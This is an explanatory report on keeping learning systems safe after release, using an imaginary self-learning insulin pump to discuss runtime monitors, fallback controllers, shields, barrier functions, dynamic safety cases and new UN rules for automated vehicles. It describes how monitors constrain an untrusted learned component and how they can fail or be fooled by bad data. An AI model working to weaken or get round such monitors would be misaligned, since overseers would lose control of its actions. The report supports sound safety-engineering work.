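Suppose developers try 100 versions of the pump's network on the same 1,000 recorded nights, and every version has a true failure rate of 3%. An average version fails on 30 nights. If the versions fail independently, the best of them will fail on only about 17. On 1,000 new nights, it would fail on about 30, because it is no better than the others. Similar versions tend to fail on the same nights, so the best version's apparent advantage would usually be smaller than this.

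The simplest remedy is to test each proposed model only on data collected after the developer proposed it, as Feng and colleagues did. If data are scarce, the manufacturer can keep the test set away from the developers and limit what they learn from it. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning from it.

Feng and colleagues also point to two methods from 2015. The "reusable holdout", by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, shows developers a slightly randomised test result only when it differs enough from the training result. The "Ladder", by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, reports a new best score only if a model beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so developers can't build on tiny chance gains. But neither method can evaluate an update that uses a measurement missing from the old records, such as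 heart rate from a new sensor.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Ten thousand pumps supply plenty of new data for testing, but the outcomes in those data depend on doses chosen by an earlier version of the software. For example, if a wearer's glucose fell steeply on 100 evenings, 40 might end in dangerously low blood sugar without any action, but only four if the pump detected the fall and cut insulin every time. A model retrained on these records without the doses would estimate that steep falls are dangerous only 4% of the time. It might then stop cutting insulin, and the 36 episodes that the cuts had prevented would return.

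Adam and colleagues addressed this problem in two papers. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) covers feedback loops that degrade models, and a 2022 paper covers how errors grow when developers update deployed models. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites both. The loop can also corrupt the test oracle. Feng and colleagues give the example of a cancer blood test whose results change what doctors and patients do next, so it may be impossible to establish what would have happened without the test.

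One proposed remedy is to calibrate the model's outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining on data influenced by earlier outputs can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The amplification has an upper limit if the model is consistently calibrated, which roughly means that its outputs occur as often as the corresponding cases do in the data. Suppose 60% of unclear meal photographs show large meals. A model that labels them all "large" adds a strong bias to the next training set, whereas one that uses the label 60% of the time preserves the proportion. In experiments with images and text, models that sampled in this way tended to be more stable. This remedy doesn't suit a pump, which can't choose doses at random to keep its records balanced.

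The pump's manufacturer can also record every dose and the reason for it, and use both in retraining. But these records won't show the 40% risk if the pump cut insulin on all 100 evenings. The manufacturer therefore has to keep records from people whose insulin an earlier version didn't control, and test each update on those records too. It could also randomly vary the size of the cut on a few evenings, but only within a range that doctors consider equally safe, so it couldn't do this on the most dangerous evenings.

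## The case for letting a system learn under a runtime monitor

A change control plan limits what the imaginary pump may learn. The manufacturer could instead let the dosing model learn freely and limit which of its doses the pump delivers. The manufacturer would then make no safety claim about the model. A small runtime monitor would check each proposed dose, and a fallback controller would take over whenever the monitor rejected one. Neither part learns, so the evidence gathered for both before release would still hold on day 200.

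Engineers call this design runtime assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) assumes that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture around it to keep that behavior from affecting safety. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system. Runtime assurance makes this unnecessary, provided that the monitor and the fallback controller can handle any dose that any version proposes.

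### Using simplicity to control complexity

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It grew out of 1990s work on upgrading control software while it runs. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) uses a sorting program to explain the principle.

Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works, but can't verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one with a small verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The component then checks whether the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

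Doses are harder to check than sorted lists, because no quick test can show that a dose is right. Sha's monitor for control systems checks what state a command would leave the system in. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives the rest "the benefit of doubt". Such a monitor in the pump would accept a dose that left the wearer's glucose at an unhealthy 190 for a few hours, but reject one so large that the fallback controller could no longer prevent dangerously low glucose.

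Sha also gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify a patient's behaviour, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. In the Boeing 777, the untrusted part is the normal flight controller, which is complex and highly optimised software. A secondary controller uses simpler control laws that were developed for the 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

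Engineers have to verify that faults in the untrusted part of such a design cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts run on time, and that the simple controller works despite the faults the engineers have assumed. In the pump, the dosing model must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use so much of the processor that the monitor misses its five-minute deadline.

### One cycle under ASTM F3269

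The standards body ASTM International turned this design into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard followed drone research at NASA between 2015 and 2017 on avoiding the ground, staying inside a permitted area and making forced landings. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), sets requirements for four trusted components around an untrusted "complex function", which can be a learned model, a commercial part with no certification evidence, or a person.

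Each cycle begins with an input manager, which checks data before the other trusted components use them. It can compare independent measurements with a known model of how they should relate. For example, if the pump's wearer enters a large meal but glucose hasn't risen after an hour, the input manager could stop counting that meal as a reason for more insulin.

The safety monitor then evaluates the untrusted function's output, its effect on the whole system, or both. If the monitor detects a problem, it commands a switch to pass on the output of a recovery function (the fallback controller) instead. There may be several recovery functions, such as a gentle turn and an emergency landing, but the monitor must select only one at a time.

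The last step is to return control to the model, if that is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn in *ASTM F3269* of "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth. A pump that took control from its model below 90 and returned it at 91 might switch repeatedly throughout the night.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a system that steers an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing. A monitor called R2U2 checks rules in temporal logic, including rules for switching to a different network. These rules use waiting times to prevent rapid switching. One allows a switch only if the camera image has been too blurred for ten seconds and the new network has been inactive for at least 20 seconds.

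The monitor and fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If an error in an aircraft's steering could be catastrophic, they must meet level A, although the learned component need not. Together, they must also cover every condition in which the learned component operates. If either is missing for some condition, developers must supply it or prohibit operation in that condition. ASTM intends this arrangement to let developers upgrade the untrusted function, here the learned component, after certification with as little renewed approval as possible. A model that changes every night is an extreme case of such an upgrade.

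### Where to put the switching boundary

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback controller can still recover. Engineers therefore first find the set *R* of all states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. They then find every state the system could reach before the fallback takes effect, whatever commands the learner gives. The learner may keep control only while all of those states are in *R*.

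Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The fallback needs half a second to take over and can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. At constant speed, the drone would travel 10 metres during the delay and 50 while braking. But a badly trained learner might accelerate during the delay. If it can do so at 3 metres per second squared, the drone could reach 21.5 metres per second and need about 68 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at least that far from the edge, plus whatever margin the engineers add for wind and position errors.

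This calculation allows for every command the learner could give, so it remains valid however the learner changes. But it depends on the drone's braking, the delay and the maximum acceleration staying within the assumed limits.

The 2017 edition of F3269 divides the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide and switch, the time for the fallback to start, and the time for the aircraft to respond. For more complicated motion, engineers use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach in a given period. This is usually too slow to do in flight. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes computing in advance the possible movements over the next 5 to 20 seconds and storing them in tables by speed and acceleration. The monitor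 then looks up the movement and adds it to the current position. This is a position paper, and it leaves out other aircraft that nobody can control or predict.

The monitor's limit is partly a design choice. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) reports simulations of the runway system from many starting positions. When the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. About half succeeded at 40 feet, and all did at a much wider limit. A wide limit avoids needless interventions, but on a narrow runway it could let the aircraft leave the paved surface before the monitor acted.

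### One blocked dose

For the pump, suppose it is 11 p.m. and the sensor reads 150. The wearer has 0.5 units of extra insulin still active, beyond the background insulin everyone on the pump receives, and the model proposes another 0.6. The fallback controller gives only the preset background dose, and nothing at all below 70. (These figures are illustrative.)

The monitor assumes that each unit of extra insulin can lower glucose by up to 60 mg/dL. It also allows for a fall of 1 mg/dL a minute from other causes, such as exercise earlier in the evening. The fallback may take 20 minutes to respond to such a fall, because the sensor lags by up to 15 minutes and the next dose is five minutes away. The monitor therefore estimates the lowest glucose as

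150 − (1 × 20) − 60 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 64.

This is below 70, so the monitor rejects the dose. Without the extra 0.6 units, the estimate is 100, so the fallback can still recover.

The monitor had to check the dose before the pump delivered it, because insulin cannot be removed once it is in the body. F3269 also allows a monitor to watch only the behaviour of the whole system, but with the wearer's glucose at 150, such a monitor would detect no problem until the reading fell, after the insulin had been delivered.

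### Correcting the dose with a shield or a barrier function

Simplex replaces the learner's whole command with the fallback's, while a shield changes only commands that could break a requirement. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, starting with a requirement in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the world may respond to each action.

An algorithm computes the shield before the system runs, by treating control as a game against the world. It marks every state that breaks the requirement. It then marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until no more states change. Each remaining state has at least one action that avoids the marked states, whatever the world does next. The shield allows only such actions, either by giving the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or by replacing an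 unsafe choice afterwards. The guarantee holds from the start of learning, as long as the model of the world includes everything the world might do.

In the 11 p.m. example, the shield would allow up to 0.5 units, the largest dose that keeps the estimated lowest glucose at 70 or more. A 0.5-unit dose would leave no margin, so the next extra dose might have to be zero.

Control barrier functions reduce doses more gradually. Engineers define a margin *h* that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Here *h* is the estimated lowest glucose minus 70. They then require the margin to satisfy

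d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* starts at *h*₀ and the inequality always holds, then after time *t* it is at least *h*₀e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero. At each moment, a filter picks the command closest to the learner's that satisfies the inequality.

The pump acts every five minutes, so it needs a discrete-time version. Suppose the designers let each dose use at most a fifth of the margin. Without another dose, the margin is 100 − 70 = 30 mg/dL, so a dose may use at most 6 mg/dL, which corresponds to 0.1 units.

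| Method | Extra insulin delivered | Estimated lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.6 units | 64 |
| Simplex | None | 100 |
| Shield | 0.5 units | 70 |
| Barrier function | 0.1 units | 94 |

The shield interferes least, but it also depends most on the estimate being right. If one unit actually lowers this wearer's glucose by 65, the lowest value would be 65 with the shield's dose and 91 with the barrier function's dose.

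In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) take a policy that a neural network has already learned and monitor whether a learned barrier function satisfies its conditions along the system's path. One of their monitors estimates the time left before a violation, so it can warn in advance. They then retrain the policy and barrier networks on the states that triggered warnings, which improved safety in two control tasks. Because their method assumes neither a fallback controller nor knowledge of how the system responds to commands, the results are evidence that retraining can repair a policy but don't guarantee that the repaired policy is safe.

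### How much reliability a simple second channel adds

If the learner and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 dangerous situations, multiplying the two rates to get one in a million understates how often both fail together. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some situations are harder than others, so when either one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. For example, the pump's model and its monitor might both fail during an evening of exercise after a late meal.

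Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by estimating the probability that the simpler channel is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A channel is imperfect if it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The inspiration was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

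Write *p*_A for the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*_B for the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the simple channel is perfect depends only on its design. Once both probabilities are known, a difficult demand may make the complex channel fail, but it doesn't change the probability that the simple channel contains a fault. If *p*_A is 10⁻³ and *p*_B is 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

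In practice, assessors have only beliefs about the two probabilities, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the development team is equally likely to be good, giving *p*_A = 10⁻⁴ and *p*_B = 10⁻³, or poor, giving 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Multiplying the two averages gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the average of the two products is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, twice as high. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, look for safe ways to handle this uncertainty, as do Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

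A more basic problem for the learning pump is that nobody can measure *p*_A for the model a wearer will have on day 200. If the manufacturer assumes nothing about that model, it has to allow for one that fails on every demand, so *p*_A = 1. The bound is then *p*_B alone, and the illustrative figure rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻².

This means there is a 1% chance that the monitor and fallback contain a fault that could let a dangerous dose through, not that the pump would fail on one dangerous night in 100. Like any systematic fault, it would be in all 10,000 pumps or in none. If none has it, no dose the model ever proposes can cause this kind of failure.

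The manufacturer could also test the monitor on thousands of bad doses and estimate how often it fails. But that estimate would depend on the kinds of bad dose in the test, and a model that keeps learning may later produce other kinds. A proof that the monitor rejects every dose above the limit holds whichever doses the model produces, so proof is especially valuable when the other channel learns.

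The manufacturer could recover some of the first factor by restricting the learner. If a change control plan kept *p*_A below 0.1, the bound would be ten times lower. The two approaches therefore work well together, but the manufacturer would then have to support a claim about the learner after all.

A claim that the monitor is "perfect" also has to cover the data it uses. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled faulty measurements of the angle between the wings and the airflow. That software had no independent backup, unlike other parts of the flight controls. If the pump's only glucose sensor reads 150 when blood glucose is 90, the model may propose too much insulin and a correctly programmed monitor may accept it.

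### Which aircraft have learned in flight

Flight experience supports parts of this design, but only some of the aircraft learned in the air. An early example was the third X-15, an American rocket plane with an adaptive controller that adjusted its gain, the strength of its response to errors, during flight. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controller then began a sustained pitch oscillation that kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

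The adaptive controller helped turn a recoverable dive into a fatal one, though it wasn't the only cause. A modern monitor could check for this kind of oscillation and switch to a fixed-gain controller. The switch would have helped only if that controller could recover an aircraft diving at nearly five times the speed of sound.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adapted in flight. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a stuck tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but the pilot's roll corrections tended to set off oscillations. The pilot could switch back to the conventional controller. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, with a network that learns the difference between the designers' model of the aircraft and its real behaviour. A human safety pilot serves as the fallback.

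Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 has a much larger record in service. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. It waits until almost the last moment when a pull-up would work, then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force introduced it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The untrusted component in this case is the pilot, who may be unconscious or looking the wrong way. Its record shows that a late automatic intervention can save lives without interrupting pilots so often that they switch the system off.

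Machine-learned pilots have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, since December 2022, and in 2023 they flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The developers trained them in simulation and changed the software between flights, so these pilots did not learn in the air. Safety pilots were on board and could take over. NASA's runway work involved no flights. He and Schumann used fully trained networks in a flight simulator.

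| System | What adapted during operation | What could take over |
|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Controller gain | Pilot |
| NASA's F-15 | Neural network | Pilot and conventional controller |
| Experimental aircraft in Nagarajan and colleagues | Neural network | Safety pilot |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Nothing | Automatic pull-up |
| X-62A | Nothing | Safety pilots |
| Runway system with R2U2 | Nothing (simulation) | Simpler navigation, or stopping |

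The aircraft that learned in flight had a pilot as the last resort, and the automatic fallback with the best record protects against mistakes by people rather than by learned models. An example in F3269 combines both kinds of backup in a small-aircraft autopilot that keeps learning under a monitor, with an automatic recovery function as the first backup and the pilot as the second. The example is only a design and provides no failure rates. A pump would also have to work without a human backup while its wearer sleeps.

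### Systems with no safe state to fall back on

Runtime assurance is easiest when the fallback can stop the system. An aircraft rolling slowly along a runway can brake and call a remote operator, and a reactor can shut down. An airliner in the air has to keep flying, so its fallback controller must be able to land it.

The pump is between these cases. It can stop insulin for a while but not for many hours, so its fallback gives the preset background dose, which may be adequate for a night but not after a large meal. Needless interventions can also cause harm, because the wearer gets too little insulin whenever the monitor blocks a dose they needed. Littlewood and Rushby count unwanted activation as a failure in its own right in their analysis of monitored systems.

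Even a good fallback may stop working when the system changes physically. Engineers calculate the switching boundary for an intact aircraft, so it no longer applies once part of the tail has broken off. Learning in flight would help most after that kind of damage.

Drift creates the same problem in the pump. The monitor assumes that one unit lowers glucose by at most 60. Suppose a wearer finishes a course of steroids and the true figure rises to 90. The shield would still allow 0.5 units in the 11 p.m. example, but with 0.5 already active the lowest glucose could be

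150 − 20 − 90 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 40,

which is dangerously low. The model might adapt to the new sensitivity within a few nights, while the monitor keeps the old one.

The manufacturer could set the monitor's figure to 90 for everyone. The shield would then allow at most 0.17 units instead of 0.5, and less sensitive wearers would often get too little. The manufacturer could instead ask doctors to set the figure for each wearer, but a doctor may not see the wearer for months. If the monitor learned the figure itself, it would be another learning system that needs assurance. A monitor permissive enough to let the model adapt fully may be too permissive to protect the wearer. For the pump, this seems a more serious objection than the lack of a way to stop.

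### What the learner learns from blocked actions

Frequent intervention can also distort learning. Suppose the model proposes 0.6 units, the shield reduces this to 0.5, and glucose falls by 30. One unit therefore lowers glucose by 60. If the pump records the proposed dose instead of the delivered one, the model will estimate only 50 per unit. To lower glucose by 60, it will propose 1.2 units when 1.0 would be enough. The shield will intervene more often, which adds more false records.

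Recording the delivered dose prevents this error, but the model may keep proposing dangerous doses because the shield always turns them into safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the learner for each blocked action so that it learns to avoid such actions. This should reduce its dependence on the shield, but a heavy penalty could also teach the pump's model to give too little insulin, especially if many of the blocks were unnecessary.

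Frequent interventions are therefore a useful warning. The 2017 edition of F3269 treats repeated use of a recovery function in one mission as a possible sign that the untrusted function isn't working properly. The pump could stop learning and return to the doctor's settings if the monitor blocked more than, say, five doses in a night.

There is little experimental evidence on systems that retrain in service under a monitor. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for the US Navy, which hopes to track aircraft on ships' decks. The researchers tested it on small images of handwritten digits, rotated further over time. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees.

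When the rotation changed slowly, retraining kept accuracy higher for longer, and the monitor raised an alarm for versions that had not adapted enough. When the rotation changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. Each trial was run only three times, and the task was reading digits, where an error is far less serious than a wrong dose.

The design also breaks the rule that the monitor must not depend on anything that learns. A "manager" network weighs the classifiers' outputs and estimates how reliable they are, and the monitor uses those estimates. But the system can retrain the manager along with the classifiers, so the same bad data could make both the outputs and the estimates wrong.

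## The case for renewing the safety argument from operating evidence

After a wearer finishes a course of steroids, the imaginary pump's monitor may still use 60 mg/dL as the most that one extra unit of insulin can lower glucose, although the true figure has risen to 90. The claims in the safety case have not changed since release. Some engineers therefore want manufacturers to keep checking those claims against data from use and to withdraw any that the data no longer support.

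A manufacturer can combine this approach with freezing, advance approval or a runtime monitor, because each of those depends on assumptions that may stop being true.

### Rushby's runtime certification

In *Runtime Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2008) proposed an early version of this idea, in which some of the work of certification could happen while a system runs. Certifiers traditionally examine the software and all its evidence in final form, which they cannot do if an adaptive system creates some of its functions during use.

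Rushby wanted runtime methods to supplement pre-deployment assurance. He thought conventional assurance had become good enough that accidents seldom happened in conditions engineers had anticipated, so most of the remaining danger lay in conditions they hadn't. He expected broken assumptions to be the main source of software failure.

He suggested writing parts of a safety case as theorems of the form

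*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that requirement *R* follows from the design *S* and the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. For the pump, *R* might be "the fallback controller can always keep glucose at 70 or above". The assumptions would include a fall of at most 60 per unit of insulin and a sensor lag of at most 15 minutes. A correct proof stays correct for as long as the design stays the same. But the assumptions may become false, and a machine can check some of them in service.

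A broken assumption doesn't always mean a failure is close. If a wearer's sensitivity rises to 90 on a night when the pump gives no extra insulin, the wearer is not harmed. Rushby therefore allowed for a range of responses, from recording the event to starting a repair.

Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. A unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. Rushby points out that tolerating faults would be easy if software could always tell which components were faulty.

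Engineers also have to choose the right things to check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge had generated the correct commands for the fuel pumps, but a known fault kept it from sending them. Rushby traced the problem to faulty requirements, so checking the computer against its detailed requirements would have found nothing wrong. He suggested checking something more directly related to safe flight, such as whether the fuel pumps run at least once an hour.

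### Three claims from the pump's safety case

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015. In such a case, each claim names its assumptions, and each assumption has an indicator that engineers can measure in use. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is open again, and nobody may rely on it until someone has investigated. Part of the pump's safety case might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

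| Claim | Assumption | Indicator and limit |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks every dose from which the fallback could not recover | One unit of extra insulin lowers this wearer's glucose by at most 60 mg/dL | Estimated fall per unit is above 60 on three days in any 14 |
| The pump has accurate enough glucose readings for dosing | Sensor readings are within 20% of blood glucose | More than 5% of finger-prick blood tests across the fleet differ from the sensor by over 20% in a month |
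| Nightly learning does not cut meal doses below what the wearer needs | Wearers eat the meals they enter | Glucose fails to rise after more than 10% of entered meals in a week |

Suppose the pump estimates that, for the wearer who has come off steroids, each unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by 85 on Monday, 92 on Wednesday and 88 on Thursday. The first claim reopens on Thursday. The pump then stops giving extra insulin automatically, pauses its learning and displays a request for a doctor to set a new figure.

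The manufacturer reopens the claim for one wearer, and the other 9,999 pumps keep operating as before. If 400 pumps crossed the same limit in a month, the manufacturer would have to reconsider the figure of 60 for everyone. It would also have to reopen any broader claim that depends on the first one, such as "the risk of a fatal overdose is acceptably low".

When an indicator crosses its limit, engineers still have to investigate the cause, because the false assumption may belong to a different claim from the one the indicator monitors. The pump estimates the fall in glucose per unit of insulin from its sensor, so a wearer who sleeps on the sensor after a dose may seem to have become very sensitive to insulin. The first indicator would cross its limit, although the false assumption belongs to the second claim.

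### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020, calls measurements of this kind safety performance indicators. Each one has a threshold and a link to a claim in the safety case. The pump's average glucose is useful, but it is a safety performance indicator only if crossing some limit would put a claim in doubt. A breach of the threshold reveals a defect in the safety case even if nobody has been hurt.

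Indicators give faster warnings if they count common events. Suppose the safety case allows one episode of glucose below 54 for every 1,000 nights of use. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 pumps would have about ten episodes a night. If the manufacturer reopens the claim whenever a night has 20 or more, it would have a false alarm about once in 300 nights. If the true rate doubled, the manufacturer would have a 78% chance of noticing within two nights.

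The manufacturer could instead count dangerous failures themselves. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet would have about nine a year. A limit of 15 a year would give a false alarm in roughly one year in 30. But if the true rate doubled, the count would stay under the limit about a quarter of the time, and the manufacturer might wait most of a year to find out.

The faster indicator is useful only for dangers that also produce brief episodes of low glucose. If a new batch of motors occasionally kept running and emptied the insulin reservoir into the wearer, the number of brief episodes might hardly change before the first death.

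### Monitoring duties for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system for the driving system's whole life, and continuously monitor and report its performance in service, according to UN News (2026). Vehicles must record safety-relevant data. They must also drive at least as well as a competent human, as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

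The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

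Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The secretary of the working party behind it told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. That is more plausible than the "roughly one month" after adoption that WAM reported, because countries in the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object.

These rules give operating evidence an unusually large role. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. But the details of monitoring seem unsettled. The topics in a working document dated 13 May include thresholds, system updates and how to put monitoring into practice, and the agenda for a later meeting includes safety performance indicators, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer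 therefore knows that it must monitor its vehicles but may not know which result would oblige it to act. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Estimating performance by situation

A learned component's average performance across all use can hide a dangerous weakness in some situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides a system's operating domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate estimate of the component's performance in each. The data could come from tests, operation inside a safety envelope, or running the component in the background, often called "shadow mode".

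For each situation, the method counts successes, *r*, and failures, *s*. With the settings Herd and colleagues use, the estimated success rate is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2). With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Each observation lowers the uncertainty.

The system may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to fog and 0.2 to clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the fog failure count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count. The method can also combine the estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

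Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates moved towards the true values. They then trained an object detector on many driving photographs and measured how many people it detected in other photographs, out of all the people shown.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
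| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show that the detector missed 17 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Engineers could respond by barring the vehicle from those conditions or collecting more data in them. When Herd and colleagues combined the results from the separate situations, the overall estimate was still 0.653, but its uncertainty was 21 times higher than when they pooled all the photographs.

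The small samples also make the estimates fragile. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some of the clear-day results to other conditions and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations, without creating false confidence. But under their own formula, mistakenly counting only 1% of the clear-day results as fog would raise the fog estimate from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look more trustworthy than the right one.

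The test was also done outside service, on photographs that people had already labelled, so the researchers knew which pedestrians the detector had missed. A car on the road has no such labels, and it can't report a pedestrian that none of its sensors or software detected.

The method also never discounts old data, which is a more basic problem for a learning system. Suppose a pump's wearer has dangerously low glucose on 4 of 400 nights, changes jobs, and then has it on 4 of the next 40. The risk is now about 10% a night, but the formula counts all 440 nights equally and gives about 2%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to add a way to discount older evidence. The manufacturer could instead restart the count whenever the model changed, but the pump's model changes every night, so the count would never cover more than one night.

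### When a changed system can keep its old evidence

The manufacturer therefore needs a rule for deciding which evidence about the earlier model still applies after an update. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for doing this with contracts. A contract specifies a component's assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. If engineers can show that an updated component meets the same contract and that its outputs keep the same meaning, they may need to recheck only that component. If the update changes what the outputs mean to other components, they may have to re-examine several other claims.

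The contract for the pump's model might require it to return a dose of between 0 and 3 units within one second. Every nightly version can meet this requirement, so the evidence that the monitor has time to check each dose carries over. But a dose can meet the contract and still be wrong, so the contract doesn't support a claim that wearers spend 70% of their time in the healthy range. A stronger contract would preserve more of the evidence, but the pump would have to verify every night that the new version meets it.

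Evidence can also stop being valid when the component hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a shift in the data that removes the basis for a monitor's threshold without making the system less safe. If the pump's limit of 60 came from a trial with adults and doctors began prescribing the pump to children, the manufacturer would need new evidence for the limit even if no one had been harmed.

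In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study learned models that predict the consequences of actions. They treat the deployed system as one versioned combination of model weights, stored memory, monitor thresholds, controller and other parts. After an update, they want developers to check that the system still does its job and to revisit every claim and assumption the update affects. Developers should also compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of tests and on newly discovered hazards, with the pass marks set beforehand. They count a rollback as successful only if the whole earlier combination is working again by a deadline.

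Wang and colleagues present these steps as unvalidated recommendations. They found that most studies test a single release, and they warn that one successful update isn't evidence of sustained safety.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, found a similar gap in research on AI agents. Of 262 papers on validating such systems, only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. They describe a system that still appears to comply with the rules because its release evidence remains on file, although its tools or stored knowledge have since changed. They also found no settled way to decide when observed drift should void earlier evidence. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the count doesn't reflect their quality. But the agenda by Zheng and colleagues also treats rules for updating evidence as unsolved, so a pump manufacturer would have to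 write and defend its own rules.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital withdrew a model when the model's operating conditions changed. The model, a fixed system from the medical records software supplier Epic Systems, warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the hospital switched it off in April 2020 because it was giving spurious alerts.

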